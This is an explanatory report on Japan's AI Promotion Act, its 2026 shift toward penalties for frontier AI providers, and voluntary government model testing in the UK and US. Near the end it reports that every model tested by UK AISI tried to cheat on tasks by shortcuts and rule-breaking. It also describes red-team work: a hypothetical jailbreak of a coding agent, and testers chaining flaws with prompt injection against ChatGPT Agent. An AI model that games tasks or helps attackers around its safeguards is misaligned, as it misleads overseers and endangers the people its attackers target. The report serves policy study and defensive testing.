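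The guidelines' wording for developers of the most advanced systems became softer. The previous version stated that these developers should comply with the Hiroshima AI Process's code of conduct, which covers testing for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. In their marked-up draft of 12 March 2026, the ministries wrote instead that it is desirable for these developers to refer to the code, and the final summary also only refers them to it. Neither wording was enforceable, but officials who want to press these developers now have a weaker text to cite.

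### A hospital-software firm adds a purchased model

A hypothetical firm with 60 employees sells record-keeping software to Japanese hospitals. It wants to add a feature that drafts discharge summaries, which tell a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital, so it buys access to a language model from an American company. The American company is the developer, the software firm is the provider, and each hospital is a business user.

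The firm begins with a risk assessment, in which it lists what could go wrong and ranks each problem by severity and likelihood. A summary that leaves out a drug allergy could kill someone, so that risk ranks above a clumsy sentence. The firm also compares the conditions the developer expected with those in its customers' hospitals. A model tested mainly on English text may misread the abbreviations that Japanese doctors use. It then decides whether to offer the feature at all. If it does, it sets goals and designs controls, such as requiring a doctor to approve every summary, and it repeats the assessment when the model or the rules change.

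The firm needs information from the model's developer for much of this. Under the guidelines, the developer should explain the model's intended uses, foreseeable risks, safety measures and known faults, how it collected the training data, and what each update changed. It should also warn that performance may shift after launch. But it does not have to hand over source code or everything it has documented, and it may protect trade secrets. The ministries advise companies to settle their responsibilities by contract, which would make some of this advice enforceable in court. A firm of 60 people may struggle to get such terms from a large foreign developer that offers every customer the same contract.

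Under the ministries' draft text, a firm should name a person who is accountable for the system, train its staff, record its decisions and keep the records where people can find them. The firm's continuity plan might have hospitals go back to writing summaries by hand if the model goes offline.

Next, the firm tells hospitals that the feature uses AI, what it should not be used for, what has gone wrong so far and how to handle patients' data. It also writes terms of service and a privacy policy. According to the draft text, if a hospital also uses the model's output to help decide which patients to treat first, it should tell those patients that it uses AI, have a person make a reasoned judgement, and explain the result if a patient asks.

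The hospital should have a contact point for patients who complain that a summary was wrong, and should work with the software firm on the answer. The firm should decide in advance how it will respond when its product harms someone, and report on its progress where necessary.

The steps so far are advice, except where a contract makes them binding. The firm's legal duties come mostly from older laws. The personal data law governs how it handles patient records, and copyright law also applies. If the feature suggested diagnoses, the law on medical devices might apply too. A patient harmed by a bad summary could sue under ordinary civil law. In April 2026 the economy ministry published a guide to how that law applies to AI. One Asia Lawyers Group recommends reading the guide alongside version 1.2. The guide distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that people rely on instead of their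 own judgement, so it could matter whether a doctor checked the summary or just clicked "approve". If officials investigate an incident, Article 7 requires the firm to cooperate, though it faces no penalty under the Act for refusing.

### Training data: disclose or explain

The government went further on training data after artists and publishers complained that AI companies used their work without permission. It published a draft "Principle Code" for generative AI in December 2025 and took comments until late January. Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement* reports that an expert panel largely approved the text in August 2026.

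Under the draft principles, companies should publish an overview of the programs that collect data for them online, and should avoid collecting from pirate sites. They should also answer certain requests about whether a particular work is in their training data. For example, a manga publisher preparing a lawsuit over an AI-generated image that closely resembles its work could ask the AI company whether it had trained on the original. Users who generate something with AI could ask similar questions. The principles also cover foreign companies that offer services for Japan. They do not require anyone to reveal trade secrets or sensitive security information.

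The government had adopted the principles by the start of September, according to *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (Amber V, 2026). It planned to start accepting companies' responses around autumn and to publish a list of the companies that comply, with links to their disclosures. Companies that do not comply will have to explain why but face no penalty. Many Japanese internet users welcomed the effort, while others doubted that companies, especially large foreign ones, would follow unenforceable rules.

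The doubt is reasonable, because the companies with the most to hide have the most reason to stay off the list. A public list is still better than the general request for transparency in the December guidelines, because anyone can see which large developers are missing, and a publisher can consider that when choosing an AI supplier. But the list will not show whether a company's answers are true, and the trade-secret exception lets a company withhold the details that a copyright owner would most need in court.

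### Japan AISI

The government set up Japan AISI in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, with several ministries taking part. AISI's tasks are to develop standards and guidance for AI safety, study how to evaluate AI, and research safety technology and cases. It also works with its counterparts abroad.

Much of AISI's published work helps companies test their own systems. In September 2024 it released a guide to what a safety evaluation should cover and another on red teaming, in which testers attack a system the way an adversary would. It later revised both guides and released an evaluation tool. To save work for companies that follow both Japan's business guidelines and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, it matched the two point by point. AISI (2025) has also compiled a factsheet on AI safety documents and institutions in Japan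 and abroad.

The hospital-software firm could use the red-teaming guide to check whether someone can trick its feature into revealing another patient's records. It could do little about weaknesses in the purchased model except add safeguards around it. Someone with deeper access to the model has to test for those weaknesses.

The government has been moving Japan AISI towards that kind of testing. Besides promising more staff, the first Basic Plan called for the institute to carry out technical evaluations itself, according to a summary by the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune. In an emergency proposal four days before the cabinet adopted that plan, an LDP subcommittee urged a much larger role for the institute, with UK AISI as the benchmark. It wanted Japan AISI to sign cooperation agreements with the world's main developers, and to rely on other public and private bodies until it could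 do the technical work itself. NICT, a public research institute, is already developing a platform for testing the reliability and safety of language models. In July 2026 the second plan added advance evaluations of frontier models to Japan AISI's work.

### Why companies might comply without penalties

A company usually has practical reasons to follow administrative guidance. It will deal with the same agency again, and may want its support or a say in its next set of rules. Kyoko Yoshinaga, a researcher at Keio University, argues that these ties make voluntary AI guidelines effective in Japan. *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (Yoshinaga, 2025) lists several pressures on companies.

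Yoshinaga considers reputation one of the strongest pressures on Japanese companies, because they fear losing public trust far more than they fear legal penalties. The government may be able to add to this pressure by publishing the names of companies that violate their duties. Like Fukuoka, Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* reads Article 16 as allowing this, although the Act's text does not mention naming.

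Companies also help write the guidelines, and Yoshinaga thinks this commits them to following the result. Eleven members attended the government expert panel's meeting on 5 December 2025, while the guidelines were in draft, and five of them worked for Japanese companies (Sony, NEC, Hakuhodo DY, Sakana AI and ABEJA), according to the panel's minutes. No members from foreign companies attended. If taking part creates commitment, this commitment is weakest among the American developers whose models many Japanese products run on.

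Procurement gives the government something closer to a sanction, because a supplier that ignores the principles of the AI Guidelines for Business could lose business. The Digital Agency applied those principles to government contracts in May 2025, in a guideline for ministries that buy or use generative AI. This matters a great deal to a company such as NEC or Fujitsu, but less to the invented software firm if its customers are all private hospitals, unless those hospitals start to copy the government's terms.

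Companies also know that stricter rules may follow if they ignore the guidelines. Political scientists call this kind of threat the shadow of hierarchy. When the Diet passed the Act, committees in both houses asked the government in writing to consider binding measures, scaled to the level of risk, if new dangers emerged that existing laws and guidelines could not handle.

Yoshinaga's account explains well why a large Japanese company would comply, but it gives no figures on how many do. Its best evidence is that many technology companies already followed the three earlier guidelines that the ministries merged into the current ones. Yoshinaga also warns that foreign companies that ignore guidelines could face operational restrictions or closer oversight, though officials would need another law to impose such restrictions. Yoshinaga accepts that the approach depends on trust and that the government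 may need stronger rules if voluntary measures fail.

### Adoption, small firms and two warnings

Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo reviewed the strategy in the journal *Risk Sciences* in 2026. They mainly argue, according to KeAi Publishing's summary *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it*, that Japan started from a different problem than most countries. Few people used AI, public trust in it was low, and farms, care homes, building sites and shops were short of workers. Many companies ran on old computer systems whose engineers were about to retire. The government thought the more urgent danger was that people would not use AI.

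In Wang and Yokoyama's surveys of several countries, Japanese respondents scored among the highest on tests of AI knowledge but were the least confident in their own understanding. Wang and Yokoyama conclude that Japanese people hold back from AI because they do not trust it, rather than because they reject it. This supports the government's view that reassurance promotes use, though it does not show that guidelines without penalties would reassure people.

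Since the Diet passed the Act, personal use of generative AI has risen sharply, and the share of companies trying it has approached international levels. The Act may have helped, but the tools also improved greatly over the same period, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the two effects.

The gap in AI deployment between large and small companies has not narrowed, and companies still rate their own progress in digital transformation near the bottom of the scale. Wang's explanation is that promotion makes AI cheaper to try but does not supply what a company needs to rebuild its work around it: money, technical staff, and managers with the authority to change how people work. Small firms lack all three. The second Basic Plan emphasises changing how organisations work, which suggests that the government reached a similar conclusion.

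The same shortage probably affects safety, because a company without technical staff to install AI is unlikely to have anyone to assess its risks, question a developer or keep the records the ministries want. During the 2026 update, the ministries heard that the guidelines were getting longer and had to stay usable for small businesses and local governments. They responded with a draft handbook for beginners and a chatbot that answers questions about the guidelines. These make the advice easier to find, but a small firm still needs someone with the time to follow it.

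Wang and Yokoyama also warn that voluntary compliance protects poorly against rare events with severe consequences. The pressures Yoshinaga describes help explain why. A company that repeatedly mishandles personal data loses customers and government goodwill, but a developer whose model has never caused a disaster has a good reputation even if its precautions are inadequate and it has just been lucky.

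The other warning is about path dependence, where an early choice makes later alternatives harder to adopt. By writing promotion into a statute, Japan may have made regulation harder to introduce when it needs it. Ministries and companies plan around the existing law, and those that benefit from it will defend it. Wang and Yokoyama see a partial safeguard in the yearly revision of the Basic Plan, which continued through a change of prime minister and does not require the Diet to reopen the Act. A new plan can redirect ministries, but the government would have to go back to the Diet to create penalties.

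## Why Japan moved towards penalties in 2026

Fourteen months after the AI Promotion Act took full effect, a working group in Japan's Cabinet Office recommended penalties for AI companies that defy the government. The group feared that people would misuse highly capable AI or that it would behave unexpectedly, and that existing law could not handle the harm. It also reported that some companies had not cooperated with inquiries under the Act.

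### The first inquiries under Article 16

Article 16 directs the government to collect information about AI and study cases of harm. Officials began work under it before the AI Strategic Headquarters existed, according to the Cabinet Office paper *ＡＩ法に基づく調査研究等について*. They chose to study AI that produces sexual deepfakes and AI that employers use in hiring and staff appraisal.

In the deepfake inquiry, officials looked at what the available apps could do, how many people had suffered harm and how the images spread. They found that anyone could now make such images easily. A nonprofit group was learning of more and more victims, so officials expected the problem to grow. In the employment inquiry, they found that companies in Japan already sold systems that help with job interviews, pay reviews and staff assignments. Only some employers used these functions, but officials expected more to follow.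 In both cases, they decided to keep studying the issue with the relevant ministries and to consider countermeasures.

Both inquiries examined a whole market. Officials can learn a good deal about a market from customers, victims and the products themselves, even if some companies will not talk. They have far fewer other sources on how one developer protects its model from misuse, because the developer holds most of the evidence. The Cabinet Office listed developers' safety measures among the matters that Article 16 inquiries should cover.

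Japan's dispute with X in January 2026 shows how little the government could do when a company did not respond. People had used Grok, the AI service on X, to make sexualised images of others without their consent. Japanese officials sent X written questions about how it prevented AI images from violating people's privacy and likeness rights, according to Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026). The Cabinet Office also asked X for immediate improvements. On 16 January, the minister Kimi Onoda said that X had not responded, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). Onoda promised to examine every option, including legal measures, if matters did not improve. Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines had already restricted access to Grok.

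It is unclear whether the dispute with X was an Article 16 inquiry. The subject overlapped with the first deepfake inquiry, and Article 16 allows the government to ask questions and urge changes, as it did with X. But a ministry can send a company a letter doing both without relying on any particular law.

In a draft of 18 November 2026, the working group wrote that the government had carried out inquiries under Article 16 and that "some operators" had not cooperated. The draft did not name the companies or identify the inquiries, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026). X's silence in January 2026 fits the description, but X may have replied later, and the group may have meant other companies.

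This makes the complaint hard to weigh. If a frontier developer withheld information about its safeguards, that would be strong evidence that voluntary cooperation had failed where the risks are greatest. If the silent companies were small makers of deepfake apps, the problem would be different, and the proposed amendment, which applies only to highly capable AI, would probably not solve it. The group also did not use publicity, the mildest sanction available, which Fukuoka thought Article 16 already allowed.

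### Enforcement as a matter of fairness

Some of the pressure for penalties came from people who wanted to make business easier. On 29 June 2026, seven members of the government's Regulatory Reform Promotion Council published an opinion on rules for the age of AI, *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見* (Ochiai, Nakamuro, Ashizawa and colleagues, 2026). They wanted ministries to replace detailed technical requirements with standards for results, and to let companies choose how to meet them. They argued that this would work only with stronger enforcement. Japan's enforcement in digital technology and AI, they wrote, was not always adequate by international standards, and the country needed better sanctions and more capacity to apply them.

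They were also worried about competition. Some large foreign companies had in effect launched new services in Japan through their chatbots and AI agents without settling whether the services were legal. Establishing whether a new AI business complied with existing law could take years. Even approval for Japan's regulatory sandbox, which lets companies try out new businesses under special arrangements, took about eight months on average from first consultation, according to figures a minister gave the Diet in April.

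The panels that prepared the 2025 Act had worried that penalties would hold back Japanese industry. Ochiai and colleagues argued that weak enforcement also hurts Japanese industry if careful domestic companies wait for permission and foreign ones do not. Their opinion did not propose penalties for frontier developers in particular, but it gave supporters of growth a reason to accept sanctions.

### Thirty days from first meeting to outline

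In its second Basic Plan of July 2026, the government committed to keep reviewing the Act. The Cabinet Office then set up a working group on how the system should look (制度の在り方検討ワーキンググループ), which first met on 28 October. Its chair was George Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo. The six other members were two more professors, two lawyers, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. The lawyers, Tonomura and Okada, had helped draft the stricter law that the ruling party considered in early 2024.

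At the first meeting, members identified several weaknesses in the existing Act, according to the minutes described in 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). The minutes do not attribute the remarks to individuals. One view was that voluntary information gathering worked in some places but not others, and that it might be time to make some disclosure compulsory. Members also asked whether officials could use Article 16 to demand a report when harm was only likely, since the article deals with cases in which someone's rights have already been harmed. For a power station or a bank, a report would often be most useful before the harm occurs.

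Members also saw a gap in industry-specific laws. Those laws mostly apply near the point of use, for example when a hospital or carmaker puts AI into service. They do not cover the development and testing of a general model.

Some members at the meeting were more cautious, saying that privacy and industry laws already handled many problems and that an AI law should not try to cover every risk. They warned that companies might hold back if they could not tell whether the rules applied to them, and that the burden would fall mostly on domestic companies if Japan could not enforce its rules abroad. But members also raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct criminal penalties where public safety was at stake, which would have gone further than the eventual proposal.

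Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told an international conference on 9 November that Japan was reviewing the Act and related laws. Two days later the group heard from six AI companies, and its secretariat presented a first sketch of the new duties. For the third meeting, on 18 November, the secretariat circulated a fuller draft instead of convening the members in person. The government presented an outline of the bill on 27 November, thirty days after the group's first meeting.

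### Which AI the new duties would cover

The secretariat divided AI into two levels of capability and risks into two types, and proposed new hard law for only one of the four combinations.

| | Specified risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI above a set level of capability | New binding duties | Existing laws and guidelines |
| All other AI | Existing laws and guidelines | Existing laws and guidelines |

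The specified risks are serious social disruption from cyberattacks, from terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and from AI that behaves unexpectedly. The new duties do not cover a biased hiring tool, even if it runs on a frontier model, nor do they cover a small model that helps someone write a simple computer virus.

The group presented the new duties as an exception to the 2025 approach. In the draft of 18 November, it judged that regulating AI development and use as such would not be appropriate and saw no need to change the policy of promoting AI. Existing laws and guidelines would remain the normal response. This follows the 2025 panels' rule of legislating only where voluntary action falls short. The new duties would also fill part of the gap those panels left on loss of control.

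The duties would fall on companies that provide AI as a service. The secretariat reasoned that criminal law and industry laws already cover much of what users do. The group also wanted to spare most companies that build another company's AI into their own products. It wrote that the government should think carefully before imposing the same duties on them if the original provider has already taken the legally required precautions. If a Japanese software firm buys access to an American model, the main safety duty would therefore probably stay with the American company.

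The group's second test would cover foreign services that people in Japan use "to a certain extent". A provider with a substantial number of Japanese users can see that Japanese law applies to it, while one with a handful may not know. The 2025 Act applies to foreign companies only through the broad phrase "any person", so an explicit rule would remove one possible excuse for ignoring the government.

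### Safety measures, reports and orders

The secretariat's first outline had four parts: a duty to take safety measures, reports to the government, official recommendations, and orders backed by penalties. A week later, the group split reporting into two duties. Companies would have to report serious harm without being asked and answer officials' demands for information. The group also added a wider role for Japan AISI.

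*日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, summarises a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo that gives examples of the safety measures. Companies would have to make their AI refuse questions about how to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. They would also have to stop it from overstepping its limits, for example by breaking into another company's servers when no one intended it to.

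These two kinds of measure need different tests. Testers can check refusals by posing as attackers and asking for forbidden help in many ways. It will be harder to check that an agent never exceeds its permissions, because the failure may appear only during a long task in an unfamiliar computer system. The Kyodo examples include a goal for each kind of measure but no acceptable failure rate. No known safeguard works every time, so the law or its guidance will need to set such a rate for companies to know what counts as compliance.

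If officials consider a company's measures inadequate, they first recommend improvements. If the company ignores the recommendation, they issue an order, and if it disobeys the order, it faces a penalty. The recommendation would work much like administrative guidance, while the order and the penalty would be the upper steps of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid.

The group called these penalties "indirect". A company would become criminally liable only after refusing an official demand, not merely for building a dangerous model or failing to install a safeguard. Officials can use an order to specify exactly what one company must fix, so the general duty in the statute can stay broad. This eases the 2025 panels' worry that penalties make a law inflexible.

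The drawback is that a company can neglect safety, wait for officials to notice, and then comply without paying anything. A company might try this if it expects few official checks, since frequent checks would leave it little to gain.

The group's draft was inconsistent about whether a company could be penalized for concealing a serious incident. Its list of matters for the statute included penalties for breaching the duty to report, which could cover concealment. But its explanation of indirect penalties confined them to companies that ignored a request for a report or a recommendation to act, so a company that hid an incident would be safe until officials learned enough to ask. The draft also referred to penalties for ignoring recommendations, while Kyodo reported that officials would first issue an order. The wording of the bill will have to settle both points.

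### The reported fine and prison term

Press reports of the November outline agree on the main powers but differ in how much detail they give about the penalties. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), by the news agency Jiji Press, presented the outline as a way to strengthen the government's authority and said it was apparently written with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. A longer version of the Jiji story, Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), added that AI operators would have to report serious incidents and that the government could punish those that disobeyed its orders.

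*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a Pakistani technology site, reports that a business that disobeyed an order could be fined up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), and an individual could go to prison for up to a year. It also describes on-site inspections, penalties for false reports, and public naming of companies that ignored recommendations or orders.

The Jiji and Kyodo accounts do not mention the fine or the prison term, and the draft of 18 November left the type and size of penalties open. The figures may well be right, but they come from one secondary report and are unconfirmed. Faisal's outline of the powers is more reliable where it matches the Jiji and Kyodo accounts, as it does on incident reports and on the sequence of recommendation, order and penalty.

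If the figures are right, Japan's maximum fine would be lower than those in the foreign laws the group compared. The secretariat listed the EU's maximum for general-purpose models as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, and the maximum civil penalty in California and similar US states as $1 million. Japan's fine would probably not deter a large developer, though a prison term could concern its managers more.

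### A cyberattack under the present Act and under the proposal

In a hypothetical case, an American company sells an AI coding agent with several hundred thousand users in Japan. An attacker poses as a security tester and gets the agent to find a flaw in the software that runs a Japanese container port. The attacker uses the flaw to shut the port for four days, and police find signs that the agent helped.

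Under the present Act, the American company had no enforceable duty to make its agent refuse the request. The police can pursue the attacker, and the port can seek compensation under its contracts and ordinary civil law. The Cabinet Office can ask the company how the attacker got past its safeguards and whether anyone tried the same method on other Japanese targets, and Article 7 obliges the company to cooperate.

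If the company sends its public safety policy but withholds the agent's logs, officials can ask again, offer advice and perhaps publicise the refusal. They can compel an answer only if another law applies. If the attacker had also tried a second port and failed, officials might not even be sure that Article 16 covered that attempt, because it had not yet harmed anyone's rights.

Suppose the proposed amendment is in force and the agent is capable enough, and popular enough in Japan, to fall under it. Before any attack, the company would have to train the agent to refuse to help with intrusions, or find another way to block such requests. If officials learned that an easy trick defeats these measures, they could recommend a fix before anyone used it on a port.

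After the attack, the company has to report the serious harm. It also faces a penalty if it refuses an official demand for information. The group wanted the government to be able to demand information when serious harm was likely, as well as after it had occurred, so that officials could also ask about the second port. Japan AISI could test whether the trick still worked. If it did, the government could recommend a repair and then order one. Under the amendment, a company that repaired the agent after the recommendation would pay no penalty, however poor its original safeguards were.

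The largest gain is therefore that the government would learn sooner how the attack happened and could warn other ports while the method still worked. The first attack might still have happened, particularly if the company had met a reasonable safety standard and the attacker had found a new way round it.

The result could have been quite different if the attacker had downloaded an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained weights for anyone to run. The attacker could have removed the safeguards and run the model on a private computer. No service provider would have had logs of the attack, and an order to the original developer would not have changed the copies already in circulation. Members of the working group also raised the problem of open-weight models whose developer nobody can identify, and the draft did not resolve it.

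### What the companies asked for

The six companies at the hearing on 11 November were NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from the United States. The Cabinet Office withheld the papers that Sakana AI and OpenAI submitted, so outsiders cannot compare OpenAI's position with that of its main rivals.

Anthropic's Japanese branch told the group that voluntary efforts by AI developers were "insufficient". It supported clear rules and government oversight, limited to developers of the most advanced models. It said the legally binding duties should include incident reports and a risk report every six months. It also asked that one model evaluation and one report satisfy several countries, and that reports to the Hiroshima AI Process count towards the legal duty.

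Anthropic's call for rules on itself is a reason to take its view seriously, but the company also has a commercial interest in those rules. Laws in California and the EU already bind frontier developers. If Japan accepted the same evaluations and reports, a Japanese requirement would add little to Anthropic's costs, while any competitor that did not yet do this work would have to start.

Google warned against a "rigid approach" and asked the government not to impose duties that companies must fulfil before releasing a model. Partly because companies already report cyber incidents under other rules, Google wanted any AI reporting duty to fit those rules and to cover only cases that had actually caused serious damage in Japan. But it also asked the government to apply safety standards to every operator, regardless of size, nationality or whether it publishes its model weights, which would include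 Google's smaller and open-weight competitors.

SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer of language models, worried that if the rules could not reach services run from abroad, only companies that took precautions in Japan would bear the cost. It wanted rules that worked the same way wherever a provider or its servers were. It also asked officials to demand only the information they needed and to avoid burdensome requests for trade secrets.

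The draft that followed a week later met many of these requests. The group promised to align Japan's rules with foreign ones, protect confidential information and avoid duplicate reports, and it explicitly included foreign services. It did not adopt Google's narrow trigger for reporting, because the group wanted officials to be able to collect information before serious harm occurred. The draft also did not list the six-monthly risk reports that Anthropic had suggested. Officials would have learned about weaknesses from these reports in ordinary times, so without them the government will depend more on tests and on recognising when to request information.

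Equal treatment in law does not settle SB Intuitions' concern, because a developer with no staff or property in Japan may be able to ignore a fine that a company with both would find hard to avoid. Kyodo had identified the same difficulty after the second meeting. *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (IT之家, 2026), another Chinese summary of Kyodo's reporting, described protecting Japanese users as an unsolved problem if the law covered American developers. The group did not propose blocking foreign services that disobeyed.

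### The missing capability threshold

The group has not decided how capable an AI must be before the new duties apply, and almost everything else in the proposal depends on that threshold. A low threshold could apply the duties to Japanese developers whose models pose little danger, while a high one could exempt a cheap model that is unusually good at hacking.

At the first meeting, the secretariat presented the training-compute thresholds that the EU and US states use. A member replied that the compute needed for a given capability would fall, so Japan would also need to sort models by measuring what they can do. The draft of 18 November would cover AI capable of playing a central part in causing serious harm, and might exempt services designed for a narrow purpose.

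That description fits the risk better than a compute figure, but companies will find it harder to apply. A developer has to test a finished model to find out whether it can plan a serious cyberattack, and the result may change when someone gives the model better tools. The group also promised to make the duties clear and predictable. It could use compute to decide which models to test and the test results to decide which ones to regulate, much as Heim and Koessler recommended for compute thresholds generally.

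Japan AISI's role matters partly because someone would then have to run or check the tests. Officials had been working on a stronger institute well before they proposed penalties. A government working group discussed the subject three times in February and March 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026). In Faisal's account of the November outline, the institute would assess an AI's capabilities and whether its safeguards are adequate. The draft of 18 November promised the institute a larger role but did not define that role's limits.

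The institute cannot assess a model properly without access to it. A developer that says it is below the threshold may also refuse officials the access they need to check. The law could prevent this by letting officials demand information from any developer that might plausibly be above the threshold, before they decide whether the full duties apply. The group had not settled whether the law should do this, or whether the duties would begin during research, during development or only once a company offers a service. If they begin only with a service, they would not cover a powerful model that a company uses internally, even if it could break into other companies' computers.

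The government also has to decide how many Japanese users amount to use "to a certain extent". Kyodo reported in mid-November that the government planned to publish its overall plan by the end of 2026. According to Faisal, it aims to submit the bill to the Diet's ordinary session in 2027, which usually opens in January.

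## Government testing of AI models by agreement in the United Kingdom and the United States

The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, test frontier models from leading developers, often before public release. Developers give them access voluntarily, whereas Japan's working group wants a law that requires developers to answer officials' questions. A company that refuses access breaks no law, and neither institute can stop a release.

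### How a voluntary test works

A test starts with an agreement between the institute and the developer. The American institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. It has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, broadly describes the terms, which cover tests before and after release, joint research and shared information. It does not explain what happens if a company delays or limits access.

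The developer then gives the testers access to the model. Ordinary customers get a version with safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. These refusals keep testers from seeing what the model can do, so they also need a version that will answer. According to NIST, developers frequently provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

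Testers examine how the model could help someone cause harm, such as an attacker looking for flaws in a bank's software. They also attack the safeguards to see how easily someone could get that help from the version on sale. CAISI can do this work in classified settings, and experts from other agencies join in through the TRAINS Taskforce. This also helps align government bodies, because the defence and cyber agencies see the same results.

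The institute then tells the developer what it found. According to a UK government factsheet on UK AISI, developers use the findings to strengthen their safeguards and to take the risks into account when deciding on deployment. The decision remains the developer's, so a company that learns of a serious weakness can fix it, delay the launch, restrict access to the model or release it anyway.

Publication is the least certain step in government testing. Developers often summarise outside tests in a system card, a document that describes a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards. But the company writes the card, and readers usually have no government report to compare it with.

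### Two governments test ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. That September, OpenAI described government tests of the agent in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*. CAISI's testers used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version. They found two security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

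OpenAI's engineers at first thought that other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. The testers then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, in which an outsider slips instructions to the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI reported fixing the flaws within one business day.

UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI gave the testers models with some protections switched off, unreleased versions of the safeguards, and access to the reasoning of the automated monitor that looks for dangerous conversations. The testers sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, changes to how it enforced its rules, and more training for the programs that detect dangerous content.

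This is good evidence that government testers catch things a developer misses, because OpenAI had no reason to invent a mistake by its own engineers. The details of the repairs came mainly from OpenAI, which had sound reasons not to publish a working attack, so customers could not check that the flaws were gone or that no similar ones remained. CAISI found its two flaws in a product that people were already using, so early access had not kept them out of the released version.

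### Existing regulators and shared principles

UK AISI deals with frontier models, while older regulators handle most other uses of AI in Britain. The government proposed this division of work in March 2023 and confirmed it a year later in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Each regulator applies five principles within its own field: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. For instance, the data protection regulator updated its guidance on AI, and the competition regulator reviewed the market for foundation models.

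Regulators working separately can contradict one another or all overlook the same risk. DSIT therefore set up a central team to monitor risks across sectors and keep the regulators' work consistent. It also backed a joint advice service from the regulators for communications, competition, finance and data protection, for companies whose products fell under several of them. The regulators shared £10 million to build up their expertise.

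The task force that became UK AISI started in 2023 with £100 million. The institute has since hired more than 100 technical staff. It is a research organisation inside DSIT with no power to make or enforce rules. In 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute, and the institute described its new remit as clearer and more focused.

### The frontier AI law that never came

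In 2024, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) recognised that no single regulator covers frontier models. It argued for binding requirements on the few organisations that build the most capable models, and accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate. But it wanted to understand the risks better first, and promised a law only "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do".

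Labour won the election that July with a manifesto promising binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, repeated the aim that month but listed no AI bill. More than two years later, Britain still has no frontier AI statute, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

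Ministers have acted on parts of the problem. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office announced security measures in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026) reported that they included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents. Five weeks later, the committee still counted ten gaps in the country's framework. Developers have no duty to report incidents or to prove that a model is safe before release, nobody independently verifies their safety claims, and the government has no power to halt a deployment.

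The delay has weakened Britain's bargaining position. Segerson and Miceli's model predicts that companies will agree to do less when they think a law is unlikely, and successive British governments have given them reason to think so. The model does not explain why developers cooperated with UK AISI anyway. They may have wanted free expert testing, a government's goodwill, or some influence over later rules.

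### What UK AISI has found

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was its first public analysis of trends across two years of testing. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 per cent on the institute's biology questions and 48 per cent on its chemistry questions. Models had far surpassed these experts in biology and were catching up quickly in chemistry. The institute cautioned that knowledge alone does not make a model as useful in a laboratory as a trained researcher. It therefore tested whether models could write experimental procedures and work out why an experiment had failed, and found considerable progress there too.

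According to Computer Weekly's summary, models completed about half of apprentice-level cyber security tasks, up from under 10 per cent two years earlier. In 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time, which might require a person to have ten years of experience. The length of cyber tasks that models could finish unaided was doubling about every eight months, a rate that would increase it eightfold in two years. A reassuring test result can therefore go out of date quickly, and an institute that tests a model only at launch will miss what people later learn to do with it.

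The safeguards had improved as well. Testers look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to break its safety rules on nearly any subject. Over several generations of models, the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours. The institute's reports to developers probably contributed to this progress, but needing several hours would not deter a determined criminal.

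The AI Security Institute began checking whether models cheat, meaning that they reach a goal by means the testers did not intend or allow. In 2026 it found that every model it checked tried to cheat, which casts doubt on test scores. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had to find strings of text hidden in simulated computer systems by exploiting security flaws. Each task had rules and an intended solution, but the models sometimes used shortcuts or broke the rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1 per cent.

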